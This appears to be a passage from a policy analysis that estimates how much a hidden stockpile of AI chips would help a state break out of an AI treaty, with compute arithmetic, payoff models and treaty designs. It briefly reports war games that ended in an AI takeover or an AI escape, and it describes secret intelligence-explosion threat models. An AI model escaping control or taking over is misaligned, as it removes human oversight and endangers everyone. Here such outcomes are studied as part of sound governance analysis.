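Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. A claim about "most" models allows for some larger ones, and Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Methods developed since then might cut the computation needed for an equally good model to a third, which is still 10^26. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large model to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in its first stage of training alone. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest that 10^26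 and 10^27 are reasonable sizes to test. The reserve would need 17 days for a run the size of Nesov's estimate for Fable 5.0 and 87 days for the first stage of the next model.

If smaller training runs were enough to build dangerous AI, even a modest reserve would be a threat, since 50,000 H100e could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 58 days. But a state could also do a run that size more easily without a reserve.

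### If the state keeps its declared chips

China probably has between 4 and 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e). *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that about 60 very large sites have about 12 million H100e, or 27 percent of the world's AI computing power, which would put the world total at about 44 million. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to China and 72 percent to the United States.

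With 5 million declared H100e, a state could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 5.8 days. Adding 500,000 hidden H100e would reduce this to 5.3 days, saving about 13 hours. This assumes the hidden chips are ready on the first day; if they took a week to switch on, the run would finish without them.

The weak point of this comparison is that no state has 5 million chips in one cluster. The chips belong to many companies, which use them for many purposes. Epoch AI estimates that even the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes Huawei's Horinger site as one of the largest in China. The site has only 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, or about 100,000 H100e, which would need more than nine months to perform 10^27 FLOP.

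The reserve is worth more if the state can bring only some of its declared chips into one run:

| Declared H100e the state can combine | Run of 10^27 without the reserve | With the reserve ready at once | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5.8 days | 5.3 days | 13 hours |
| 1 million | 29 days | 19 days | 10 days |
| 500,000 | 58 days | 29 days | 29 days |

A month could matter in a race, but a reserve that took 120 days to activate would save no time in any of these cases. Such a slow reserve would be useful for a run of this size only if the state could not combine even 240,000 of its declared chips, about 5 percent of them. Linking existing data centres would be difficult, but a government that could seize private chips would have a strong reason to try it first.

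### If the state depends on new production

The reserve matters much more if the state loses its declared chips, for example because its rivals disable them. It would then have only its hidden chips and whatever its factories could make.

Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Its flagship has about half the computing power of an H100, so the total is at most about 62,000 H100e a month. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, cites a lower range from the Institute for Progress, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's recent B300 chips for the year. If a B300 is worth about 3.5 H100s, as Somala and Bye's ratios imply, that is 18,000 to 47,000 H100e a month. The assumption of 50,000 a month is therefore towards the top of the range of current estimates.

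Chips from a factory arrive gradually. At 50,000 every 30 days, the state has about 1,667 after one day and 200,000 after 120. If it installs each one on arrival and trains continuously, the average number in use over the whole period is half the final number. After t days, the chips have therefore worked for

½ × 1,667 × t² ≈ 833t² chip-days

where a chip-day is one H100e running for one day. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 28.9 million chip-days, which the state would reach after 186 days. A run of 10^26 takes a tenth as many, but the state would still need 59 days because it starts with so few chips.

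The reserve adds 500,000 chip-days for every day after its activation:

833t² + 500,000 × (t − activation time) = chip-days needed

| Size of the run | New production only | Reserve usable at once | Reserve usable after 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 59 days | 6 days | 59 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 186 days | 53 days | 144 days |

For the larger run, an instantly usable reserve saves 133 days. A slow reserve saves only about 43, because by the time its chips are ready, the state has gained another 200,000 chips from new production and used them to complete two-fifths of the run. For the smaller run, the slow reserve saves nothing, because the state finishes the run two months before the reserve's chips are ready.

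A reserve can save time only if the state can activate it in less time than it would need to finish the run without it. Even an infinitely large reserve that took 120 days to activate could save at most 66 days on the larger run.

The assumption that engineers install new chips on arrival favors the factories. It has a large effect because the time saved depends on how much sooner the stored chips can start than the new ones. If new chips took 120 days to install, as the stored ones do, both schedules would move back by the same amount, and the reserve would again save 133 days on the larger run and 53 on the smaller.

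A state with halls ready for 50,000 new chips a month could fill them with stored chips first. The slow-reserve case therefore applies to a state that hid its chips without planning how to use them, or one whose stored servers do not fit the halls it has built for newer models.

### Which input matters most

Halving and doubling one input at a time shows how sensitive the result is. The starting point is the slow reserve and the run of 10^27 FLOP, where the reserve saves 43 days:

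| Input changed | Days saved if it is half as large | Days saved if it is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| New production | 106 | 6 |
| Activation time | 85 | 0 |
| Size of the run | 8 | 82 |
| Size of the reserve | 31 | 52 |

The size of the reserve matters least. Even 1.5 million H100e, the AI Futures Project's median forecast, would save only 56 days, and a larger reserve would probably take longer to activate. Size would matter more if the chips were ready immediately, in which case the state would finish in 19 days with 1.5 million H100e and 53 days with 500,000. A state with a slow reserve would gain more by preparing a building than by doubling its stock of chips.

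Lower utilisation increases the time saved, as a larger run does. The reserve would save 82 days if utilisation fell to 20 percent, but only 8 days if the state trained with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed of an H100. Nesov points out that Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. A rival with those chips would therefore gain more from 8-bit training than a state with a stockpile of older ones.

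Production is the most uncertain input, partly because Huawei relies on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, according to Epoch AI. One percent of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 16,000 H100e a month. At that rate, the larger run would take 329 days using only new chips, and even the slow reserve would save about five and a half months.

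Growth in production, by contrast, would reduce the time a stockpile saves. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the output of the state's factories grew that fast for one year, they would make 125,000 H100e a month, enough to finish the larger run in 118 days. The slow reserve would then save no time. A reserve may therefore lose most of its value within a year of being hidden, though China's factories may not keep up with the world's and a treaty might cap production.

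Better algorithms would also reduce the time a stockpile saves in training a model of fixed ability. At the threefold annual improvement that the MIRI draft cites, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^26 next year, and newly produced chips could complete that in 108 days. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates an improvement of about sixfold a year, which would cut the time to 76 days.

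The reserve would therefore be most useful to a state with no declared chips, weak factories, a very large run to complete and a site ready for the hidden chips. Without a ready site, the state would lose much of the benefit.

### What the formula leaves out

The calculation treats a frontier model as the product of a single training run, but developers first test many smaller models to choose a design and see which methods still work at a larger scale. The final run may take only a small part of their computing power. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million H100-hours, or about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

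Much of that money pays for serving customers, and Anthropic has not published the share that goes to experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical company that uses 66 percent of its computing power for capabilities research and development. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress to better algorithms, which it says come partly from computing power for experiments.

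Experiments make breakout slower, but they also increase the time the reserve saves. If a state had to use nine times as much computation on experiments as on a final run of 10^26 FLOP, the whole project would need 10^27 FLOP, and the slow reserve would save 43 days instead of none.

Work that people have to do reduces the time a stockpile saves. Researchers have to interpret one experiment before they can plan the next, collect data, and write training code. Suppose this work took 180 days, however many chips the state had. New production would meanwhile supply 300,000 H100e, which could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 9 more days. Adding the reserve would cut those 9 days to 4. A state that had kept its researchers busy on permitted work could start the run much sooner, so its hidden chips would save it more time.

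Reinforcement learning also makes the running time harder to estimate. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and its parameters are adjusted according to how well it did. Kaplan writes that this teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Anthropic's figures include the computation for this stage, so 10^26 covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. But the formula uses the same utilisation throughout, and chips can sit idle for much of this stage while the model finishes long tasks. Adding chips allows more attempts at the same time but doesn't make any one attempt faster.

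A state that had kept a strong model from before the treaty might also need fewer FLOP, because it could continue training that model instead of starting again. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic both sometimes do this. If continuing from an old model halved the FLOP needed for the larger run, the slow reserve would save 8 days.

### If rivals start training again

So far the target has been a model as good as the best one available when the treaty ended. Once rivals resume training, a model that meets this target may no longer be at the frontier. Progress has also been getting faster. The best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over a recent two-year period as over the two years before.

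A cheating state therefore has to compare its schedule with its rivals' schedules, as well as with how long it would take without the reserve. If the United States still had its chips, the cheating state would be far slower. The US share, 72 percent of 44 million H100e, is about 32 million, and a tenth of those could finish 10^27 FLOP in 9 days. The hidden reserve alone would need 58 days, even if it were ready at once.

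If both sides had lost their declared chips, the reserve would give the cheating state a real but short head start. Somala and Bye estimate that Nvidia will produce about 1.6 million H100e a month in 2026, roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Google's chips would add to that. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Most of this production depends on factories in Taiwan, so a war there could stop it.

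If Nvidia's output continued, all of it went to one American project, and engineers installed every chip on arrival, the project could finish 10^26 FLOP in about 10 days and 10^27 in about 33. The cheating state, with an instantly usable reserve and its own new production, would take 6 days and 53 days. It would be ahead for about the first 20 days, until each side had done some 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0.

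Installation time could reverse the result. If the American project needed three months to install each new chip, it would finish the larger run after about 123 days, ten weeks after a cheating state whose reserve was ready immediately. If the reserve took 120 days to activate, the cheating state would instead finish three weeks after the Americans.

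## Holding hidden chips in reserve or training on them in secret

A hidden stockpile saves time only after the treaty ends. Until then, a state that stores its chips gives up whatever it could have learned by using them. Storage is the better choice if the treaty will probably fail within about ten years, inspectors are much more likely to find running chips than idle ones, and engineers can start the stored chips quickly. Secret training is better if the treaty seems durable and inspections are weak, or if the stored chips would take months to start.

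Few authors have compared the two choices directly. Most published arguments about hidden chips, including those for Plan A, are based on the assumption that the state would train on them. The case for storage and the numbers used here to compare it with training therefore rest mainly on inference.

### Why a secret project would be slow

One branch of the Plan A scenario follows a secret Chinese project. A reader inferred from it that the project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in 2044, and asked why roughly one year's work would take it more than ten years. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the project would have only about 500,000 H100e, while the world would have about 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research and development.

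On those figures, open research has 200 times as many chips as the secret project and could do five years of its computing in about nine days. According to Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project also estimates that ten times as much computing power speeds up an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself) about fivefold. If the same rule held in reverse, the secret project would take 40 years to do what open research does in one. The scenario allows about 14 years, perhaps because the project can also use algorithms that others discover. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast about the plan, also report that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

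The comparison matters most when the other chips are doing similar work. Under Plan A they would be, so the secret project would take years to produce what the rest of the world already had. Under a halt like the one in the MIRI draft, nobody else would be training frontier models, so even a slow project could get ahead.

The AI Futures Project accepts this difference. It thinks 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring more under a full shutdown. In its example, negotiations over restarting AI development are still going on in 2040. By then the secret project is only a few years from automating AI research. It has also improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100, which chips in storage would not have helped it do. With those algorithms, its 100,000 chips could do what would once have taken one to ten million.

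A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the scenario's estimate that a covert project has less than a 10 percent chance of success, and its conclusion that the attempt would not be worthwhile. That conclusion does not follow from the probability alone. A 10 percent chance would be worth taking if the gain from success were more than nine times the loss from failure, and some governments might value a lasting lead in AI that highly. The reader instead objects that China would benefit whatever happened, because the deal would slow the United States. But China would get that benefit by signing, whether or not it cheated.

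### Leaked algorithms and late deals

Algorithms spread to secret projects much more easily than chips do. The AI Futures Project gives this as one of its main reasons for advancing AI through more computing power instead of better algorithms. Leaks help a state that trains in secret, but they also help one that only stores its chips, because its researchers can read published work while the chips are in storage and use it when the treaty ends.

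Plan A would make this especially easy. Companies would have to publish their new algorithms, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. As Forethought points out, a state that broke the deal could gain a large advantage almost at once by using all the banned techniques. Because those techniques would already be public, the state would have less reason to risk doing its own research in secret.

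However, a state that reads about a technique may still struggle to make it work. Davidson suggests that legal projects should favour algorithms that need very large clusters, and should design their software and hardware together so closely that the software runs badly on other chips. A state that kept old chips in storage might not discover such problems until the treaty had collapsed. If the treaty also stopped legal research, there would be little to read, and only secret work would produce better algorithms. Leaks therefore strengthen the case for storing chips under Plan A, but matter less under a halt.

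Plan A also considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal starts late, after AI has begun to automate its own development. In its scenario, the deal starts about a year before AI can take over coding. A state that signed later could copy a stronger model onto its hidden chips and have it do research there immediately, which makes secret training more attractive. A late start also makes a reserve more valuable, because less work would remain if the treaty collapsed. It probably favours training somewhat, since training helps at once and a reserve helps only if the treaty fails.

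### What the state gains by leaving chips idle

Idle chips are harder to detect than chips used for secret training, mainly because they use no power and need few staff. Secret training may become even easier to detect if it goes well. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, which is about companies, notes that leaks become more likely as more people know about a development and as the development becomes more important. Researchers who had secretly built the world's most capable model would have something important to report, while a warehouse guard might not even know that the boxes contained chips.

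Discovery might also do less damage if the chips had only been held in reserve. A government could blame a warehouse of chips on a company that had failed to register them, or on bad records from before the treaty, but a forbidden model would be much harder to explain. The chips would still violate the MIRI draft, though other states might settle for confiscating them.

Use also wears chips out. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement believes that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a secret project lasting more than a decade would outlast its first set of chips, and inspectors would be watching the supply of new ones. Stored chips would last longer, but the stock could still shrink. Another commenter expects that over time people would leak the secret, sell chips to buy-back programmes, or be tempted to run them.

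The main drawback of storage is that rivals' computing power may keep growing. Forethought estimates that under Plan A, total legal computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A fixed reserve would fall to a ten-thousandth of its original share by 2040. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without the deal might take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and a day or less if it broke down in 2040. It could finish before engineers had connected the stored chips. A reserve under Plan A would therefore be useful mainly if the declared chips were no longer working.

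### Comparing the two choices

Training in secret wears a state's hidden chips but does not otherwise use them up. When the treaty collapses, the state still has the chips, and they are already running. The case for storing them instead therefore depends mainly on whether storage is safer.

Suppose that each year the treaty has some chance of collapsing and inspectors have some chance of finding the hidden chips, and that either event ends the secret effort. The expected value of cheating is then

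value = (p + c × R − d × L) ÷ (c + d)

where

- p is the value of a year of covert progress, which is zero for chips in storage
- c is the yearly chance of collapse
- R is the value of the time the chips save at collapse
- d is the yearly chance of discovery
- L is the cost of being caught.

The expression in the first brackets is the average yearly payoff. Dividing it by c + d is the same as multiplying it by the number of years the effort is expected to last.

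These values have no natural unit, so R is set at 100 points and the others are measured relative to it. There is slightly more evidence for the yearly chances. Astral Codex Ten uses two nuclear agreements as precedents for how long a deal might last. START and its successor, New START, together covered about three decades, which corresponds to a 3 percent chance of collapse each year. The Iran deal barely lasted two years, which implies about 50 percent. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement puts the chance that espionage would expose a secret project above 70 percent. If that means within ten years, the chance of discovery is about 11 percent a year.

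The two cases below differ only in the chance of collapse and the chance that inspectors notice training:

| | Fragile treaty, good inspections | Durable treaty, weak inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of collapse | 10% | 3% |
| Yearly chance of finding stored chips | 2% | 2% |
| Yearly chance of finding working chips | 11% | 5% |
| Value of a year of covert progress | 5 | 5 |
| Value of time saved at collapse | 100 | 100 |
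| Cost of being caught | 100 | 100 |
| **Value of holding** | **67** | **20** |
| **Value of training** | **19** | **38** |

The state should hold its chips in the first case and train on them in the second.

Whether readiness for collapse is the main benefit of cheating also depends on how durable the treaty is. Under the fragile treaty, even a state that trains benefits mostly from readiness, gaining 10 points a year from it (a 10 percent chance of 100 points) and 5 from progress. Under the durable treaty, it still gains 5 points a year from progress but only 3 from readiness.

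### The point at which training becomes better

If the chips are worth the same at collapse either way, and the cost of being caught is also the same, training is better when a year of covert progress is worth more than

extra yearly chance of discovery × (cost of being caught + value of holding)

Training adds 9 percentage points to the chance of discovery under the fragile treaty, so a year of progress has to be worth 0.09 × (100 + 67) = 15 points to justify the added risk. Under the durable treaty, it has to be worth only 3.6 points.

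Changing one assumption at a time in the first case moves the switching point a long way:

| Change to the first case | Yearly progress needed for training to be better |
|---|---|
| No change | 15 |
| Discovery of stored chips costs 20 points instead of 100 | 18 |
| Yearly chance of collapse is 3% instead of 10% | 11 |
| The hidden chips lose a fifth of their value each year | 9 |
| Yearly chance of finding working chips is 5% instead of 11% | 5 |
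| Stored chips are slow to activate and worth 32 points at collapse | 3 |

The last row uses the earlier example of a 10^27 FLOP run, in which a slow reserve saved 43 days instead of 133. If the state has not prepared a site, storage is worth 10 points and training 19. Preparing a site would give inspectors more to find, but it could easily be worth the risk. Even if a finished hall tripled the yearly chance of discovery to 6 percent, the ready reserve would be worth 25 points.

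If the chips lost half their value every year, holding them would be worth about 1 point, and the state would do about as well hiding none. A late deal would have a smaller effect. Even if it doubled the value of both a year's progress and the time saved at collapse, the progress would be worth 10 points, well short of the 22.5 needed.

These results depend on the inputs, and the least certain input is probably the value of covert progress. Secret work might produce nothing useful for years and then suddenly produce a lot. The formula also assumes that a state keeps what it has learned after inspectors catch it, and that discovery and the treaty's collapse are separate events, but discovery could cause the collapse. Rivals might destroy the hidden chips and leave the treaty in the same week, so the state would lose its reserve when it had the most reason to want it.

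### Training first and storing the results

A state could also train a modest model in secret, then shut the cluster down and store both the chips and the model. The model would be much easier to hide than the chips. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fits on one small drive.

Training briefly and then storing the chips makes sense if most of the benefit comes early. The first run would show whether the chips work together and give the engineers experience, while later runs might add less. Suppose the first year of training under the fragile treaty is worth 20 points, the second 10 and the third 5. Only the first year exceeds the 15 points needed to justify training, so the state should train for one year and then stop. It would total 72 points, compared with 67 for storage alone.

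The gain is small, and it disappears if the state can't make the project secret again. The researchers would still know what they had done, and there would be electricity records and perhaps satellite images. If these raised the yearly chance of discovery during storage from 2 to 4 percent, the combined plan would be worth only 53 points. Even a rise to 2.5 percent would make it no better than storage alone.

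Early training would be more attractive if inspectors were still getting organised. If the chance of discovery in the first year were 5 percent, covert progress worth just 5 points would break even. Inspections might later improve a lot. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project expects that by 2040 lie detectors and new ways to verify the use of AI would make governments very confident that no covert project existed. Lie detectors could also expose a stockpile of chips that had never been switched on, since officials would know about it.

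A state could also store the chips first and start training when the treaty begins to fail. Russia suspended its participation in New START three years before the treaty expired, and that much warning would give a state ample time to activate its reserve. The state would also face weaker penalties if other governments had already stopped enforcing the rules. But a treaty can fail without warning, and a sudden surge of activity might lead a rival to leave.

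### What the state wants from its chips

A government has the strongest reason to store its chips if it wants them as insurance. It may be willing to keep the treaty as long as others do, but fear that a rival is cheating or will leave first. In the debate over Plan A, one commenter argued that governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would also be too frightened to build dangerous AI in secret. Another replied that they would agree on a lower limit and then secretly exceed it. Fear of AI would do more to deter governments from training than from storing chips, because stored chips can't produce an uncontrollable model.

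A legal reserve could meet some of the same need. According to Forethought, Plan A lets countries keep some chips in "cold storage", out of reach of the other side's attacks. The split would match each side's share of computing power before the deal, with 80 percent in the United States, 8 percent in China and 12 percent elsewhere. That might be enough insurance for an American government, but a Chinese government facing a reserve ten times the size of its own might want to add to its own reserve in secret.

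Storing the chips also seems better for a state that wants bargaining leverage, though it would have to reveal them to gain any. It could then present them as a late declaration and offer to give them up in return for concessions. Revealing a secretly trained model would better prove that the state could carry out a threat, but the state would also be admitting that it had broken the treaty's central rule. Other governments might respond with sanctions or an attack instead of an offer.

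Secret training is more useful than a reserve to a state that wants a decisive lead, especially if it expects to keep its declared chips. In that case, adding the hidden chips would barely speed up a training run, whereas a finished model could save the state the whole run and the experiments before it. Once the inspectors had left, the state could copy the model onto its declared chips and use it on a far larger scale than the hidden chips would allow. One commenter considers this a particular weakness of Plan A, because a secretly built model could help a state move a few percent of the world's huge declared clusters out of reach of attack.

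If the state expected to lose its declared chips, it would need the hidden ones to run any model, so it would have to be more careful about risking them in secret training. But a model trained in secret might still be worth having, because the state's remaining chips would be too few to train another one quickly.

A government's aim can also change while the chips are in storage. Davidson warns that if one side fears a rival is about to start an intelligence explosion, it will be tempted to start its own first. A government that had stored chips only as insurance could then use them to do this.

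## How the terms of a treaty change the value of a hidden reserve

Depending on the treaty, a hidden chip reserve could be worth almost nothing or a great deal, mainly because of how many other chips would still work after the treaty ended. If a state's declared chips stayed in use at home, a hidden reserve would add little. It would add more if rivals could destroy the declared chips. If governments had dismantled the whole chip industry, a hidden reserve might be the largest cluster in the world.

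No government has tried any of these designs, so the evidence comes from treaty drafts, written scenarios and war games. The AI Futures Project recommends working a plan out in detail because this can expose contradictions and unwelcome side effects, but it cannot show how likely the events are. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* notes that individual Plan A writers give the plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Friedman also objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if the scenario assumes the political change the policy needs.

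### If declared chips stay in use at home

Tom Davidson of Forethought compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then puts up huge buildings made of dry tinder. The plan would hold back new algorithms while the number of legal chips grew about ten-thousandfold by 2040. If the rules failed, the owners could use all those chips to develop more powerful AI. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to do this.

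A large stock of legal chips, or "dry tinder", makes a hidden reserve less important, because a state that broke the treaty could use its legal data centres instead. If the world's stock grew ten-thousandfold from about 200 million H100e, and China had the 20 percent share that Plan A gives it in 2040, China would have about 400 billion legal H100e. A hidden reserve of 1.5 million H100e would add only about one H100e for every 270,000 legal ones.

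Davidson may overstate how fast AI would then improve, because some experiments take a week however many chips a project has, as a reader commented on the Forethought essay. The danger would remain even if AI improved more slowly. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview, Plan A's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo describes war games in which players restricted the amount of computing power for AI development but could not see what developers did with it. Safety research made little progress, a new administration lifted the limits after a few years, and the race that followed ended in an AI takeover. Kokotajlo recalls this happening about twice in roughly ten games that began with something like Plan A.

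Davidson's alternative is to limit chips instead of algorithms. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. If that deal broke down, nobody could speed up much until they had built more chips. Governments could also allow more chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy existing data centres. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a Lightcone staff member who worked on the scenario argues that heavy restrictions on chip supply could, in many cases, gain 15 to 30 years.

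Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was a "very reasonable alternative" but that he preferred more chips, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because plentiful computing power lets developers choose safer methods even if they are ten times less efficient.

Limiting chips would also make a hidden reserve more valuable. If the world's stock stayed at 200 million H100e, 1.5 million hidden ones would remain 0.75 percent of it, and better algorithms would make each of them more useful. Those algorithms would probably leak. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, estimates that with fully transparent research, secret projects could use 38 percent of all progress. That figure assumes half of the progress comes from training with more computing power, which is hard to steal. The share would be higher if nearly all of the progress came from software.

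### Moving chips from research to customers

Governments could also leave the chips in place and limit the share of their time spent on research. Dean and Larsen proposed this for AI companies in November 2026. In their example, a company cuts research that makes AI more capable from 66 percent of its computing power to 20 percent, and uses 51 percent to serve customers. It logs every job on its chips and publishes a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Kokotajlo suggests a similar limit of 20 percent for research and training, and guesses that it would slow AI progress by a quarter to a half.

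A company could reverse the change quickly. The chips would already have power, cooling, networks and staff, so engineers would mainly have to switch the chips to different work. Experiments could probably start within days. A large training run might take longer if the chips that served customers were spread across many sites or lacked fast connections.

If the company had 1 million H100e, raising its researchers' share from 20 percent back to 66 percent would give them another 460,000. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days, so the company could start and finish it between two disclosures. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about nine weeks. At least four disclosures would fall due during that run, and customers would probably notice worse service before it ended. For a fast breakout, these legal chips would be much more useful than a warehouse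 of chips that took 120 days to activate.

The proposal covers chips that are switched off, because companies would have to report idle computing power, including spares and new racks. Dean and Larsen worry more about chips outside a company's accounts, and about companies mislabelling research as something else. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, the error would be 300,000 H100e in a country with 5 million, which is within the forecast range for a hidden reserve.

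### If rivals can destroy the declared chips

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with dry tinder. New chips would need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep working. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could stop sending the codes or seize the other's sites, and staff would probably wreck the chips before leaving. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this would roughly restore the pre-deal situation, with less risk of world war than missile strikes on data centres in the rival's own territory.

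Chips that a state hid before the deal would escape both controls, since they would need no codes and would be on home soil. Their value would then depend on the size of the protected "cold storage" stocks, 80 percent American and 8 percent Chinese, that would also survive. Forethought describes these stocks as matching pre-deal levels, while *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes a "lower, less scary amount" that reflects the earlier balance of power. The difference matters a great deal if China also has 1.5 million H100e in hiding:

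| Size of cold storage, compared with a pre-deal stock of 200 million H100e | US chips | China's legal chips | China's total with the hidden reserve | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 160 million | 16 million | 17.5 million | 9 to 1 |
| 10% | 16 million | 1.6 million | 3.1 million | 5 to 1 |
| 1% | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 1.66 million | None |

Large protected stocks would therefore make cheating less worthwhile, but they would also leave both sides with more chips for a race.

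Neither side is certain to carry out the destruction. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a government from attacking. Davidson points out that here the same fear could protect the side that cheats. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. Even a few days' delay in carrying out the destruction could be too long.

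Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be enormous and thinks it should be, so that governments destroy chips only to prevent something worse. In the interview, he imagines a new president who strongly favours AI and some US companies that say they see a safe path to superintelligence. Other countries are unconvinced but not frightened enough to wreck their economies, so the United States goes ahead. He considers even this better than the current race, because governments would have had several years to examine the risks.

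A government with hidden chips would have less to lose from mutual destruction, and might even gain from it. Under Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States would have 1.75 times as many declared chips as China. If only cold storage survived, the US advantage would grow to ten to one, so China would normally want to avoid that outcome. A hidden reserve of 1.5 million chips would reverse this only if cold storage held less than about 2 percent of the pre-deal stock.

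Friedman sees a different danger in deliberately leaving these data centres exposed to attack. Nuclear forces can be built to survive one, but in a crisis, a government with exposed data centres might use its chips for a forbidden project before it lost them, or destroy the other side's because of a false alarm. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but an attack triggered by a false alarm would be harder to stop.

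### If governments dismantle the chip industry

Several readers of the scenario asked why governments willing to accept Plan A would not simply dismantle the AI chip supply chain. A member of the AI Futures Project team replied that this might work as well or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would matter more than under Plan A.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that under Plan A, governments could adjust the speed of open research to keep it ahead of any secret project. They could not do this if research were halted. A hidden reserve of 100,000 H100e would be 0.05 percent of a world stock of 200 million, but if a treaty required chip clusters to be dismantled, there might be no other cluster of that size.

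Players reached this situation themselves in three or four of about 100 war games run by the AI Futures Project. Governments had shut down most data centres after an AI escaped, and the United States, China or both were running secret projects on small numbers of smuggled chips. The games ran out of time before it was clear which side would win. They show that people playing governments found it natural to keep some chips back, even during a shutdown they had helped to arrange. They do not show how often real governments would cheat, because the players knew the project's ideas about AI.

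Kokotajlo also argues that anyone who fears a small secret cluster should fear the status quo much more. If 100,000 chips could produce superintelligence in two years, today's leading companies could do it in months. This is a good argument for slowing those companies down, but it is less reassuring once they have shut down, because the secret project no longer has any faster competitors.

A secret project might still struggle to turn a powerful model into military or economic power. One commenter argued that it would have to build robots, chips and drones in a world that had few of them, and that other countries would notice and bomb the factories.

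### Supply chains as a legal reserve

A state could also prepare for breakout by building chip factories. In the commentary on a draft treaty closely related to its November 2025 agreement, MIRI explains that it would restrict chip-making equipment more tightly than chips because chips last only a few years, whereas a factory can keep producing new ones. Members could normally expect approval to buy AI chips from one another, but they would have no such presumption for the equipment. MIRI is especially concerned that a country could join the treaty, build a supply chain with imported equipment and then withdraw.

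A country could break out without any hidden chips by declaring every factory and following every rule until the day it left the treaty. After that, a factory making 50,000 H100e a month would match a hidden reserve of 500,000 H100e in ten months and then keep producing more. Its chips would also be newer than those in storage. But other governments would know where the factory was and could cut off its supplies or attack it.

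MIRI also considers a complete ban on new AI chips. A ban would make diversion harder, but it would give up the benefits of using more chips for permitted work. MIRI's draft instead lets members keep making chips under supervision, which MIRI sees as a reason for countries to join.

### The chance of collapse

A hidden reserve is worth more if the treaty is likely to fail. Friedman reports that Plan A's supplement *Deal Decline* estimates a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rounds this to 50 percent and considers it a greater danger than a secret project, which it gives about a 20 percent chance of overtaking the open projects or being on course to do so. According to Plan A, a complete shutdown is unlikely to be safer in this respect, since even a well-run one would "plausibly collapse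 within a decade or so", as quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*.

A 48 to 50 percent chance of treaty failure over ten years is about 6.5 percent a year, which is between the 3 and 10 percent used in the earlier comparison of storage and secret training. At that rate, with the other assumptions unchanged, holding chips is worth 53 points, while training on them is worth 3 points if inspections are good and 57 if they are weak. The choice would therefore depend mostly on the quality of inspections. The 48 to 50 percent estimate also includes treaties that decay without ending. If only half the failures were complete collapses, holding would be worth about 17 points.

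All of these percentages are judgements by people who designed or studied the plan, and there is no track record of compute treaties to check them against.

### Insurance or temptation

A reserve can make a government more willing to stay in a treaty, because it will not be helpless if the other side leaves. It can also make leaving first more attractive. A simple game with two states, A and B, shows when each effect is stronger. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives A's payoff and then B's:

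| | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 10, 10 | 1, 8 |
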